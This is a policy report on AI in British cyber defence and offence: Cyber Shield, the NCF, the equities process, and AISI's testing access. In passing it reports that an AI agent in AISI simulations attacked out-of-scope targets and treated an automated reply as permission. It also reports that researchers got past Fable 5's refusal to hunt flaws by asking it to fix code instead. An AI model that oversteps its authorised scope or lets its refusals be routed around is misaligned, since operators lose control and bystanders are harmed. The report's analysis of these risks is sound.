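The government's longer-term plan is Cyber Shield, a national system of AI agents that would defend networks as attacks happen. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, announced it in April 2026. The following month Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, said her agency had drawn up the blueprint, according to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*. The agents would identify threats to services such as energy, water, healthcare, transport and finance.

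The NCSC published more details on 7 July, arguing that attackers could now do in minutes some work that had once taken weeks, which left defenders less time to respond (Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered "Cyber Shield" for Defense*). "Red" agents would look for weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against threats in real time. The agents would work under their owners' control and would eventually contain breaches as well as detect them, according to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*. The NCSC intends to test them first with defenders in government and critical industries, then move to commercial products that more organisations can use.

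The Annual Review, published in November, still described Cyber Shield as a programme "to build" these abilities (NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026)). Cyber Shield is therefore a plan for about 2031 and offers little protection against the attacks the NCSC expects before then.

Letting agents act on live systems may be the hardest part. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supported the proposal but warned in Professional Security that a mistaken automated response in a hospital, factory or public service could cause as much disruption as an intruder. Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked what would happen to the findings of a large scanning system and whether anyone would act on them, which is a reasonable question given GC3's pilot.

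Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained the difficulty that September in the agency's *One does not simply defend agentically*. Attackers mostly face technical problems, such as how to exploit a flaw, while defenders mostly face what he called political ones, because they must convince colleagues that a change will not harm the business. An attacker can also let an agent experiment without caring what it breaks.

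Chismon proposed that organisations estimate the risk of each defensive action and automate the safest first. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reported that these are often actions that advise a person rather than change a system. He thought more research was needed on how to prove an action safe. For example, before an agent closes a network route, the organisation needs to know that no customer depends on it. AI might establish this by analysing traffic records.

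### Early access for defenders

Developers can also help defenders by giving them a powerful model before everyone else. Andy Ogles, who chairs a US House subcommittee on cybersecurity, told a hearing in June 2026 that the most advanced model had been "judged too dangerous to release publicly". Its developer had shared it with about 50 large companies so that they could find and fix flaws first, according to Hendrix's *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (2026). Ogles did not name the model, but the description fits Claude Mythos Preview.

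The preview helped to identify 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, compared with 22 in earlier testing with a Claude Opus model, according to WiredGov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026). Fourteen of the 22 were highly severe, but nobody had disclosed the severity of the 271, so it is unclear how many additional severe flaws the newer model found.

Starting with large software companies makes sense because one repair to a browser can protect everyone who installs the update. But it does little for a council or hospital with software of its own, and early access helps only until attackers have something comparable. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period a "defender's window" and says the advantage may be temporary. OpenAI would benefit commercially if more defenders used its models, but the point about time is sound.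 According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh said in December, drawing on AISI's reporting, that open-weight models were only four to six months behind the frontier.

That may be too short for the repairs. *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary from the security company Xint, claims that fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities Mythos discovered had been fully patched. It cites no source for the figure, and Xint has an interest in the subject because its staff look for such flaws. Many of the flaws had also been found recently, so a low figure would be unsurprising. Even so, early access gives defenders only a list of flaws unless somebody has the time and money to fix them.

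### Whether AI favours defenders or attackers

The argument that AI favours defenders is that, if both sides have similar models, the side with more information and control should gain more. Defenders can see their own code, test it before an attacker does, and decide how their network is laid out. Each repair also lasts, so an attacker who loses one flaw has to find another.

The opposing argument is that an attacker needs only one flaw, while defenders have to find and repair every serious one. Repairs are slow, and some old systems cannot be repaired. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, Otto (2026) reports that the security executives Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos warned in March 2026 that AI was already finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them.

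GC3's pilot hardly tested the advantage defenders get from seeing their own code, because outsiders could read that code too. The teams did know more than outsiders about the surrounding systems, which helped them judge whether a flaw mattered. The second phase should be a better test. Keeping code private gives only partial protection, since attackers can study finished software without its source code.

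The evidence that defenders can find flaws before attackers do is better. Teams found unknown flaws, and GC3 saw no sign that anyone had already used them, although a careful attacker might have left none. But GC3 also found that many models scan code about equally well, and this applies to attackers' use of them too. Withholding the best model may therefore delay attackers' search for flaws less than it delays attacks that need long, independent work, such as the one in Zero Energy.

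The pilot examined code rather than networks, so it provides only indirect evidence about network layout. Other protections had already made some of the flaws less dangerous, which suggests that good design can prevent a coding mistake from becoming a break-in.

This also weakens the claim that an attacker needs only one flaw. One serious flaw may be enough to get in, as GC3's example of the automated process shows. But an intruder usually has many more steps to take after that, and each gives defenders a chance to notice if somebody is watching. Cheap agents do make it easier to try many targets until one has the necessary flaw.

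Slow repair is the strongest reason to think attackers have the advantage. GC3's teams could find flaws faster than they could check them, and the government's improved repair time of eight days is still about 12 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in Zero Energy. The two figures measure different things, but an attacker with such a model could evidently do a great deal before a typical repair was complete.

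The pilot provides little evidence about old systems, because public repositories probably contain mostly code that somebody still maintains. Chichester said of old systems, "We can't patch everything." ITPro reported that the NCSC's Annual Review cited energy companies that still use systems never meant to be connected to the internet. Finding a flaw in one of these systems helps an attacker immediately, while the defender can only isolate or replace the system.

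Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more seems to depend on the organisation. It probably favours defenders that maintain their own software, can fix it quickly and have staff monitoring the network. It probably favours attackers where systems are old or fixes are delayed, and the NCSC's findings suggest that many British organisations are in that position.

### The NCSC's advice in December 2026

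After the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh set out what organisations should do. Help Net Security and Infosecurity Magazine list the main measures:

- Take services off the internet if they do not need to be there, put the others behind identity checks or a company's private network, and keep a record of what is exposed and who owns it.
- Fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days.
- Monitor continuously for intrusions, and be able to isolate and restore affected systems while critical services keep running.
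- Replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that staff cannot scan, patch or monitor, and until then assume that an attacker may already be inside.
- Use passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key, or multi-factor authentication where passkeys are not possible. Protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and rehearse the response to an incident.

None of this requires a frontier model. In its November guidance on agentic attacks, the NCSC said that AI would eventually be the best defence, but that AI defence programmes would need time to mature, so organisations should put the basics first (Infosecurity Magazine). Chismon warned that AI-enabled attacks would grow while automated defence "might struggle to keep up" without a different approach. The NCSC appears to think that attackers will benefit from AI agents sooner than most defenders, but that ordinary measures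 still work against AI-enabled attacks.

Fixing flaws within hours will be the hardest measure for many organisations. The government's own figure was eight days in October, and Richard Horne had said earlier in the year that the time for critical patches was "coming down to minutes" (Sky News' *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats* (2026)). A rushed repair can also cause an outage. AI could help by drafting and testing repairs. GC3 saw promise in this, but its pilot did not show that models could do it reliably.

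Disconnecting a system is more dependable because defenders do not have to be faster than an attacker, but it can be expensive if staff or customers rely on the connection. Chichester's first recommendation for organisations that cannot do everything at once was to practise for an incident. This should help staff react to an alert in time, although it does not repair anything.

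## The National Cyber Force and the offensive use of AI

The models that help defenders find flaws could also help a state break into foreign networks. In Britain the NCF is responsible for that work. It has published its general principles but says very little about AI. Neither the NCF nor GCHQ has publicly confirmed that the force has used a frontier model in an operation, tested one or helped to protect one. American officials have said more about their own plans, and the press has reported still more.

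### What the NCF does

The NCF says it carries out operations every day. King Charles opened its permanent headquarters, Ribble House in Lancashire, on 16 November 2026, and the government has committed £5 billion to the force up to 2030, according to *King Charles opens new HQ for National Cyber Force* (Martin, 2026). A new commander took over in September, but officials had not yet named them.

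Most public knowledge of the National Cyber Force's methods comes from its 2023 paper, *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice*. According to the paper, the force draws on the Ministry of Defence for military planning, GCHQ for global intelligence, MI6 for its skill in running agents, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory for scientific expertise.

Some operations target terrorists, criminals and states that use the internet to do harm across borders. Others counter threats to data and computer systems, and the rest support the armed forces and foreign policy. Operators might stop a terrorist group publishing a video, cut an adversary's communications at a critical moment, or remove images of child abuse from public websites. They also covertly contact hostile individuals to influence their behaviour.

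Under its "doctrine of cognitive effect", the NCF aims to change an adversary's behaviour, and damaging technology is only one way to do it. An adversary can often replace a destroyed system quickly, but if a system keeps running and becomes unreliable, its users may distrust their information, or each other, for much longer. For example, a smuggling gang whose messages sometimes arrive late might blame a member before it suspected an intelligence agency. The NCF keeps destructive operations as an option.

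The doctrine also helps explain why the NCF keeps its operations secret, because uncertainty adds to their effect and disclosure would help adversaries defend themselves. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how well the doctrine works, and the NCF admits that it struggles to as well. It is easier for its staff to see that a device has stopped working than to tell whether this has hindered the adversary's plans.

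The best public case study is an operation that the National Crime Agency led against the LockBit ransomware group. In *New Thinking on UK Cyber Effects*, a collection edited by MacColl, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), Monica Kello and Richard Harknett argue that the operation succeeded partly by eroding trust among criminals. The case supports the doctrine but is not evidence of the NCF's own results.

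### Law and oversight

NCF operations must fall within GCHQ's statutory functions. The three purposes in the 1994 Act (national security, economic well-being and serious crime) therefore apply to the NCF, even though about half its staff are meant to come from defence. Depending on the operation, the NCF also needs warrants or authorisations under that Act, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 or the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. In an armed conflict, the law of armed conflict applies as well.

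Ministers approve the NCF's activities. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner reviews its use of statutory powers, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee provides political oversight, and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal has jurisdiction over the force. The NCF calls this one of the strongest systems in the world. It may be, but the committee and the commissioner do much of their work in secret. Martin (2026) also noted in *UK appoints new commander of National Cyber Force* that the 2023 paper gave little detail on how ethical standards apply in practice.

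### After the Strategic Defence Review

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 recommended a new Cyber and Electromagnetic Command for the armed forces. The command leads the military's defensive cyber operations but does not conduct offensive ones. Joe Devanny explained in RUSI's *Cyber and the Strategic Defence Review* that it would streamline how the rest of defence works with the NCF and gives it tasks. The review described the command as "acting as a single Defence customer" for the NCF, according to techUK's *Defence tech and the Strategic Defence Review*.

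The NCF therefore kept its main job and gained a clearer route for military requests. By July 2026 the command was called the Defence Cyber and Electromagnetic Force. The command's creation did not settle what the NCF should become. Conrad Prince, a former senior intelligence official, asks in MacColl and colleagues' collection whether the NCF should carry out all of Britain's offensive cyber operations or help other bodies, such as the police, carry out their own.

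The review also alluded to greater use of AI in cyber operations. Devanny pointed out that it did not treat the subject systematically.

### The public record on AI

In a lecture in May 2026, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said the agency was "embedding frontier AI deeper into our operations" to improve algorithms, translate foreign languages and search large amounts of data, according to LBC's *GCHQ draws up plans for world-first national AI cyber defence system*. These are mostly tasks for intelligence analysts. She also spoke about the NCF's daily operations, but Computer Weekly's report of the lecture does not connect them with frontier models.

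The closest thing to a statement from inside the NCF is a chapter that a serving official, identified only as DW, wrote for the 2026 collection. DW argues that autonomous tools could make British cyber operations more effective in the 2030s, but does not claim that the NCF has such tools. The NCF funded the collection, though DW wrote in a personal capacity.

The NCF probably benefits from AI in translation and analysis, because it relies on GCHQ for intelligence and technology. Someone there has very likely also examined what frontier models could do in an attack, since AISI publishes such results. But neither inference shows that a model has chosen or carried out any step of a British operation.

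There is even less evidence that the NCF helps to test or protect models. According to public accounts, the NCSC reviewed the design of the Zero Energy range, but those accounts do not mention the NCF. The NCF is also not among the announced partners of the Laboratory for AI Security Research, although two of the NCF's parent bodies are. Prince notes that the force has no cyber security remit, so guarding a developer's network would not be its job. Its job might include disrupting a group that was trying to steal a model, since the NCF counters threats to data and systems.

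The silence is weak evidence either way. The NCF would probably not announce such work, and GCHQ colleagues could pass NCF experience to testers without any public record. Evidence given to Parliament might also contain more than the speeches and official papers do.

### An agent that chooses its own route

The NCF says its operations are accountable, precise and calibrated. It wrote these principles for operations that people plan in detail, and using an AI agent would make them harder to uphold.

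Suppose the NCF has approval to disrupt a server that a criminal group uses to run ransomware. NCF operators give an AI agent the goal and let it choose its own route through the network. The group rents the server from a hosting company that also serves a medical clinic, and the quickest route to the server goes through the clinic's system.

**Accountable** means that the operation is legal under domestic and international law, and ethical in line with British values. Ministers and lawyers could approve the target in this case, but not the route, because nobody knew it beforehand. If the authorisation did not cover the clinic, entering its system could be unlawful even if the agent damaged nothing. A broader authorisation might solve the legal problem, but ministers would then be approving intrusions that nobody could describe to them. Complete logs would let the commissioner review the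 operation, and a named officer could still be responsible for it, but this accountability would come only after the agent had entered the clinic's system.

**Precise** means timed and targeted using a deep understanding of the environment. The agent might intrude on the clinic even if it disrupts only the right server. Human operators improvise too, but they would probably recognise a clinic and stop. There is reason to doubt that an agent would, because GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked out-of-scope targets in AISI's simulations despite clear instructions. AISI can cut a test off from the internet, but an agent attacking a distant server needs a connection to it. Operators could block addresses they know to be off limits, but not systems they haven't yet discovered.

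**Calibrated** means that planners have carefully assessed the impact, including the risk of escalation, and keep the assessment up to date. They could estimate the effect of disrupting the server, but not of disturbing machines they had not identified. The danger is greater when the target is a state. An agent that entered a power company's network on its way elsewhere might look like the start of a much more serious attack. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* warns that autonomous agents could cause escalation, harm bystanders and interfere with their own side's other operations. Agents also work fast, so one might pass through several systems before anyone had assessed the first.

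The 2023 paper adds that cyber capabilities should be predictable and controllable. Control is easier to achieve than predictability, because software could block the agent from entering each new system until a person approved. That software would have to be outside the model, since in AISI's tests Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission.

Predictability is harder, because tests can only estimate how often an agent will go out of bounds. If an agent stayed within its limits in all 100 simulated runs, the standard 95% confidence interval would still allow a true failure rate of up to about 3.6%. A force that used the agent once a day could expect as many as 13 violations a year at that rate, and the rate might be higher on real networks than in simulation.

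An agent could meet all three principles if it chose its route only among systems that people had already identified and approved. If it were free to enter any system, it could not be precise in the NCF's sense, and its planners could not properly calibrate the harm. The restriction would, however, remove some of the speed that makes an agent attractive.

DW instead proposes replacing "precise" with "proportionate" in the principle. When a precise operation misses, planners have to start again, and the adversary may fix the flaw within hours. Under DW's proposal, operators would set the limits of acceptable harm, and autonomous tools could switch to new targets within those limits. DW acknowledges that British policy does not yet seem ready for this.

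The change would make the agent easier to justify, but it would not solve the clinic problem, because somebody has to know roughly what the harm will be to judge whether it is proportionate. Other contributors to the collection disagree about the principles more broadly. Stefan Soesanto and Wiktoria Gajos think the commitment to responsibility may limit Britain in wartime, while Prince considers it essential to public consent for this kind of work.

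### The American comparison

American officials openly say they want to use frontier AI for offence. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Sutton (2026) called for the United States to adopt it "at speed" and put it in the hands of its "cyber warriors". US Cyber Command got its first dedicated AI budget in 2026. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, has to integrate AI into attack and defence, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*.

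Novotny said the command was building systems that could switch between models from any supplier, including open-source Chinese ones. He said that existing military rules covered risks to hospitals and schools, and that the command would check that a model behaved as claimed. He also ruled out a tool with no human involved, which could mean that a person approves every step of an operation or only its start.

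Cyber Command and the NSA also have a joint task force on AI. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* cites a Politico report, based on three people familiar with the effort, that the task force will assess how to run commercial models safely on the most highly classified networks. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and most of the technical expertise comes from the NSA's AI Security Center. General Joshua Rudd, who heads both Cyber Command and the NSA, announced the task force internally.

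The evidence that the NSA uses a frontier model for attacks is weaker. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about six Anthropic engineers were there adapting it, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) attributes the report to two people familiar with the arrangement, who said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only in preparation. The report is good reason to think that the NSA was preparing Mythos for offensive work, but not that the model had broken into any particular network.

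None of this shows that the NCF does the same. GCHQ and the NSA are close partners, so the NCF could plausibly learn from the American experience. But it might also depend on American companies and the American government for access to the best models. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon at the time because it wanted to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. A British agency could avoid such conditions by using open-weight models, though these are some months behind the best ones.

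Companies may also become directly involved in cyber operations. A presidential memorandum in summer 2026 created a programme for private firms to conduct them against foreign criminal groups under government control, and Just Security notes that it does not exclude AI agents. Pia Hüsch and Charles Coventry argue in the 2026 collection that narrowly drawn warrants would be the most plausible way for Britain to let companies do such work. They consider the British debate underdeveloped.

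### The equities process

An agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can tell the maker, who can then fix it for everyone, or keep it secret and use it for spying. The British state makes this choice through its equities process, which GCHQ outlined publicly in November 2018. The process starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. Experts then weigh whether anyone could fix the flaw, how much the intelligence agencies need it, and how much harm it could do in Britain if somebody else found it. The head of the NCSC chairs the committee that oversees the decisions.

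For example, a flaw in a router would be a good candidate for secrecy if the router was used mainly by a hostile army, but a poor one if British hospitals used it, however useful the flaw was to the NCF.

The outline predates models that can find zero-days. These models could change the balance because they may find many more flaws than a panel of specialists can consider one at a time. GC3's pilot avoided this dilemma because it searched the government's own code, which departments clearly wanted to repair. A search of commercial software would raise it.

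Second, a secret flaw is useful only until others find it. If a frontier model finds one today, an attacker with an open-weight model might find it within months. The case for prompt disclosure is therefore stronger for flaws that a model found easily than for those that took rare expertise or secret information, which a rival with a similar model might still miss. GCHQ does not publish individual disclosure decisions, so outsiders cannot check whether the agencies reason this way.

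### Whether a state that attacks with AI can judge its risks

The equities process exists because one organisation has two interests in the same flaw. A critic could extend the point from single flaws to whole models and argue as follows:

1. The state uses frontier AI to attack, or intends to.
2. It therefore gains if people hold certain beliefs about how dangerous the models are.
3. The same state assesses that danger and decides what to publish.
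4. Assessors tend to favour findings that benefit them.
5. So the state is a compromised judge of AI risk.

The first premise is well supported for the United States, at least as a statement of intent. For Britain, it is an inference from the NCF's purpose and GCHQ's general use of AI.

The second is true, but the interests point in different directions. A state that wanted to keep using powerful models might play down the danger to avoid restrictions, while one that wanted a bigger budget, or special access to a model kept from the public, might exaggerate it. Readers therefore cannot correct for the bias by assuming that things are always worse, or always better, than officials say. The incentive to stay silent is clearest for a specific weakness, where silence preserves an advantage. Even then, an agency may issue a warning, as the NSA did about encryption in December.

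The third premise fits the United States better than Britain. The NSA is reportedly preparing to use Mythos in attacks, and its AI Security Center supplies the expertise for judging whether models are safe to deploy. In Britain, AISI is a civilian body outside the intelligence agencies, and the NCF does not publish assessments of models. But the NCSC assesses the threat from AI, and it is part of GCHQ, which is also a partner in the NCF. GCHQ as a whole therefore faces the conflict, even if the analysts and the attackers are different people.

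There is little direct evidence in Britain for the fourth premise. The NCSC underestimated how far AI would automate attacks, a mistake one would expect from an agency that wanted to avoid restrictions. But ordinary caution explains the mistake at least as well, and Peter Haigh gave a much starker warning in December 2026. The agencies' publications cannot settle whether they are biased, because a bias might show mainly in what they leave out.

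The usual reply is that good tests need people who know how to attack. Someone who has only defended networks may plant weaknesses that are too obvious. AISI accepted this when it hired SpecterOps, which specialises in simulating attackers, to build its ranges. NCF operators would presumably know more than a private company about how well-resourced states avoid detection, a skill that existing tests measure poorly.

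The reply justifies asking attackers to help design tests and interpret the results, but not letting them decide which results the public sees. A state can take their help without giving them that power. The reply is also only a limited defence of the NCF, since private firms can supply much of the same expertise and there is no public evidence that the NCF has supplied any. The conclusion that the state is "compromised" is therefore too strong for Britain as a whole. It is fairer to trust official findings more when outsiders can repeat the test, and less when the only evidence comes from an organisation that might itself use the model.

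## How the agencies work with civilian evaluators

GCHQ and the NCSC have worked with AISI since it began as a task force in 2023. Their cooperation includes advice on tests, joint guidance and some private sharing of results, which is the hardest part to document.

### Channels of cooperation

In September 2023 GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, was given a seat on the advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's predecessor. The board also included AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. The seat let GCHQ comment on the Taskforce's priorities but gave it no authority over them. What advice she gave is not publicly known.

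People have also moved between the organisations. Adam Beaumont, formerly a senior AI officer at GCHQ, was running AISI by December 2025. He was still its interim director in May 2026, when The Star reported that some of its employees came from British intelligence agencies. Henry de Zoete was director by September. Former intelligence officers know how hostile groups work, and whom to ask when a test raises a question that only an agency can answer. These moves are not evidence that GCHQ directs AISI's research, but someone who hoped to return to GCHQ might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed it.

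The NCSC's advice on test design is best documented for Zero Energy, whose security architecture its staff helped to review. The UK government had given a reason for such help in AISI's founding paper, which argued that only governments can run national security tests because these require "very sensitive knowledge". To take an invented example, an agency might know that a hostile group can get into networks but usually fails to move around inside them. A model that was good at moving around inside networks would then be more dangerous than its overall score suggested. Outsiders cannot tell whether secret information of this kind has influenced any of AISI's cyber tests.

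According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), it and the NCSC published joint work in September 2025 on whether vulnerability disclosure, in which outsiders privately report a software flaw so that its maker can fix it, could also work for weaknesses in AI safeguards. They published a joint article on network defence in spring 2026. Specialists from both bodies also worked on GC3's pilot, and the UK government expects both to continue in its second phase.

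AISI also has links with defence. When ministers renamed it in 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology announced that AISI would assess the risks of frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, one of the NCF's parent bodies. This connection is indirect and does not show that the NCF takes part. AISI, GCHQ and the NCSC are also partners in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK and its allies must stay one step ahead*.

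There is some evidence that AISI and the agencies exchange information privately, but most of it concerns what AISI sends. The Star reported that AISI works with the national security agencies to prepare for new threats, and that it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. So the agencies very probably receive results that the public does not. The argument in the founding paper makes it reasonable to think that they send intelligence back, but there is much less public evidence of this. Not all of the private material is classified, since AISI also has to protect developers' commercial secrets.

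### Mythos Preview in April 2026

The response to Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest public example of how the agencies work with civilian evaluators. Anthropic announced the model in early April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in networks around the world. The Star reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing.

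AISI published its findings six days after the announcement. It had probably started work earlier, since a minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI had been able to test both "Mythos and Fable" before release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)), though the minister may have meant the later Mythos 5. AISI's main result was that Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 runs. AISI stressed that it had run the tests under controlled conditions and had given the model access and explicit instructions, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*.

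On 15 April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, wrote an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They called Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". They also said that AISI had assessed frontier models' capabilities to be doubling every four months, compared with every eight previously. Their claim was broader than AISI's measurement, which covered the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete.

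In their letter, Kendall and Jarvis also left out AISI's warning that the simulated network lacked active defences. This made little difference to their advice, which was to take the same precautions as against ordinary cyber threats. They asked boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting, get certified under the government's Cyber Essentials scheme, and sign up for the NCSC's free Early Warning service. These steps would be worthwhile even if Mythos Preview proved less effective against real companies.

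The NCSC provided the practical guidance. Wired-Gov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, the press release about the letter, linked to an NCSC blog on why defenders needed to be ready for frontier AI. Officials evidently coordinated the two, but it is unclear whether the NCSC saw AISI's results before publication or helped interpret them.

The wording of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) finding changed slightly as it was passed on. On 21 April Ofcom, the communications regulator, sent the finding to operators of essential services. Black (2026), in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, called the model "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities, whereas the ministers had written "substantially" in their letter. Each letter gave only part of the result, since AISI had reported "continued improvement" on hacking puzzles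 and "significant improvement" on attacks with many steps.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, assessed how serious the threat was, which AISI's test could not do. He told Sky News on 22 April that models such as Mythos were "warning shots" and that organisations should act with "10 times urgency". But he did not consider AI a national security threat at that point, because the new models were exposing more weaknesses and had not found new kinds of attack. The NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse was more concerned about the repairs. He warned of a "wave of patches" that would bring every organisation a great deal of costly technical work, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*.

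### What pre-deployment access provides

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had begun testing models before release by February 2024. Later that year, it and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI says it has since signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind and started a collaboration with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

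AISI gets brief access to an unreleased model, usually with the model's cyber classifiers turned off. In return, the developer gets expert testing, a chance to fix weaknesses before release and some credibility with governments.

The Star reported that AISI's researchers are not told how the leading models were trained, and the version they test may differ from the one customers receive. They also cannot delay a release if they find something alarming.

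The arrangements are voluntary, so developers can decide which models to share and when. De Zoete told MPs in September 2026 that AISI's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. This wording suggests that AISI does not expect to see every model. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the field has no shared definition of "adequate" access for outside testers. Two developers could both claim to cooperate even if one gave testers a week with an unrestricted model and the other gave them an afternoon with the public version.

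### The American restrictions of 2026

In 2026 AISI's access also came to depend on the American government. An executive order published on 2 June invited developers to let the government preview their most capable models before any other partner. The threshold for qualifying models is classified, so outsiders cannot check how the government applies it.

Ten days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off every customer because it could not easily separate foreign nationals from the rest. According to RUSI, the order was partly the result of a disagreement over a possible weakness in the models' safeguards.

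iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports that forty-two security specialists signed a letter objecting to the order. They argued that other models had comparable skills, so the order mostly deprived defenders of good tools. Katie Moussouris, who had read the research that prompted the order, reported that Fable 5 had refused to look for security flaws in the code. The researchers had got results by asking the models to fix the code, then turning the output into scripts that tested the repairs. She thought removing this ability would make the models worse at fixing software.

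The order's wording covered AISI's British staff. It is not clear whether they had to stop testing, but they were running Mythos 5 by 25 July, so any interruption lasted about six weeks at most.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's*. De Zoete told Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, that no organisation outside the United States had access.

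Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). The request would only delay AISI's access, but if the American review lasted until a model's release, AISI could not test the model beforehand.

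| Model | What is known about AISI's access |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested before its release in September |
| Mythos 5.1 | No access before release on 1 September; AISI published results in October |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reportedly withheld before release on 22 September; AISI published results in October |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly withheld before release on 22 September |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Under test by 12 October |
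| GPT-6.2 Astra | Tested before release, from 10 to 13 November |

American officials had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. On 12 October, AI minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Infosecurity Magazine reported. WAM (2026) attributes the resumption to work with developers and the US government.

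AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November is better evidence that the restriction had ended than Gemini 4 Argon is, because OpenAI provided GPT-6.2 Astra before release and the reports in September named only OpenAI and Anthropic. It is less certain that the restriction had ended for Anthropic, because AISI had tested Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 by October, but both were already out.

Narayan was very confident that AISI could test the latest generation, but cautious about how long the access would last. He told Bloomberg that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. His caution seems justified, because the same administration had made the request and withdrawn it within about three weeks. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review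 amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models. In that case, other governments would have to rely on American findings they could not check.

### The American counterpart and Australia

AISI agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly with the American AI Safety Institute, share access to models and exchange staff. The American body later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a mandate centred on national security. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (AP, late November 2026) called AISI's counterpart the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, so it had apparently changed its name again. AP put the center's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's.

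AISI and the American centre still worked together in 2026, and in July they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But this cooperation did not protect AISI's access to American models two months later. The American centre's staff may well have wanted to keep sharing, but a White House decision overrides an agreement between institutes.

Narayan signed a memorandum of understanding with Australia in Canberra on 25 May 2026. AISI and the Australian AI Safety Institute agreed to share information about frontier models, including how attackers and defenders could use them, do research together and develop good practice for testing. The agreement also allows staff exchanges, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Unlike the 2024 American agreement, the published terms do not mention shared access to models. Australia could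 learn from AISI's results, but its own institute would still have to negotiate access with developers.

AISI has coordinated a wider group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, since December 2025. Its ten members include the United States, the EU, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The network can spread testing methods to countries outside Britain's intelligence alliances. Britain can more easily share secret information through the Five Eyes, which issued the joint warning on AI in June 2026.

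### Three ways to organise testing

Britain has chosen a civilian evaluator that takes advice from intelligence agencies. It could instead put the evaluator inside an agency or give the job to a regulator with legal powers, such as the EU's AI Office. The closest known example of an agency evaluator is the NSA's AI Security Center, although its reported work concerns the safe use of models on secret networks. The ratings below are judgements.

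| | Civilian evaluator | Intelligence agency | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Good | Good on attacks, less certain on AI | Depends on hiring |
| Access to state secrets | Fair | Good | Poor to fair |
| Developers' trust | Good | Mixed | Poor to fair |
| Openness | Fair | Poor | Fair to good |
| Independence | Fair | Poor | Good from developers |

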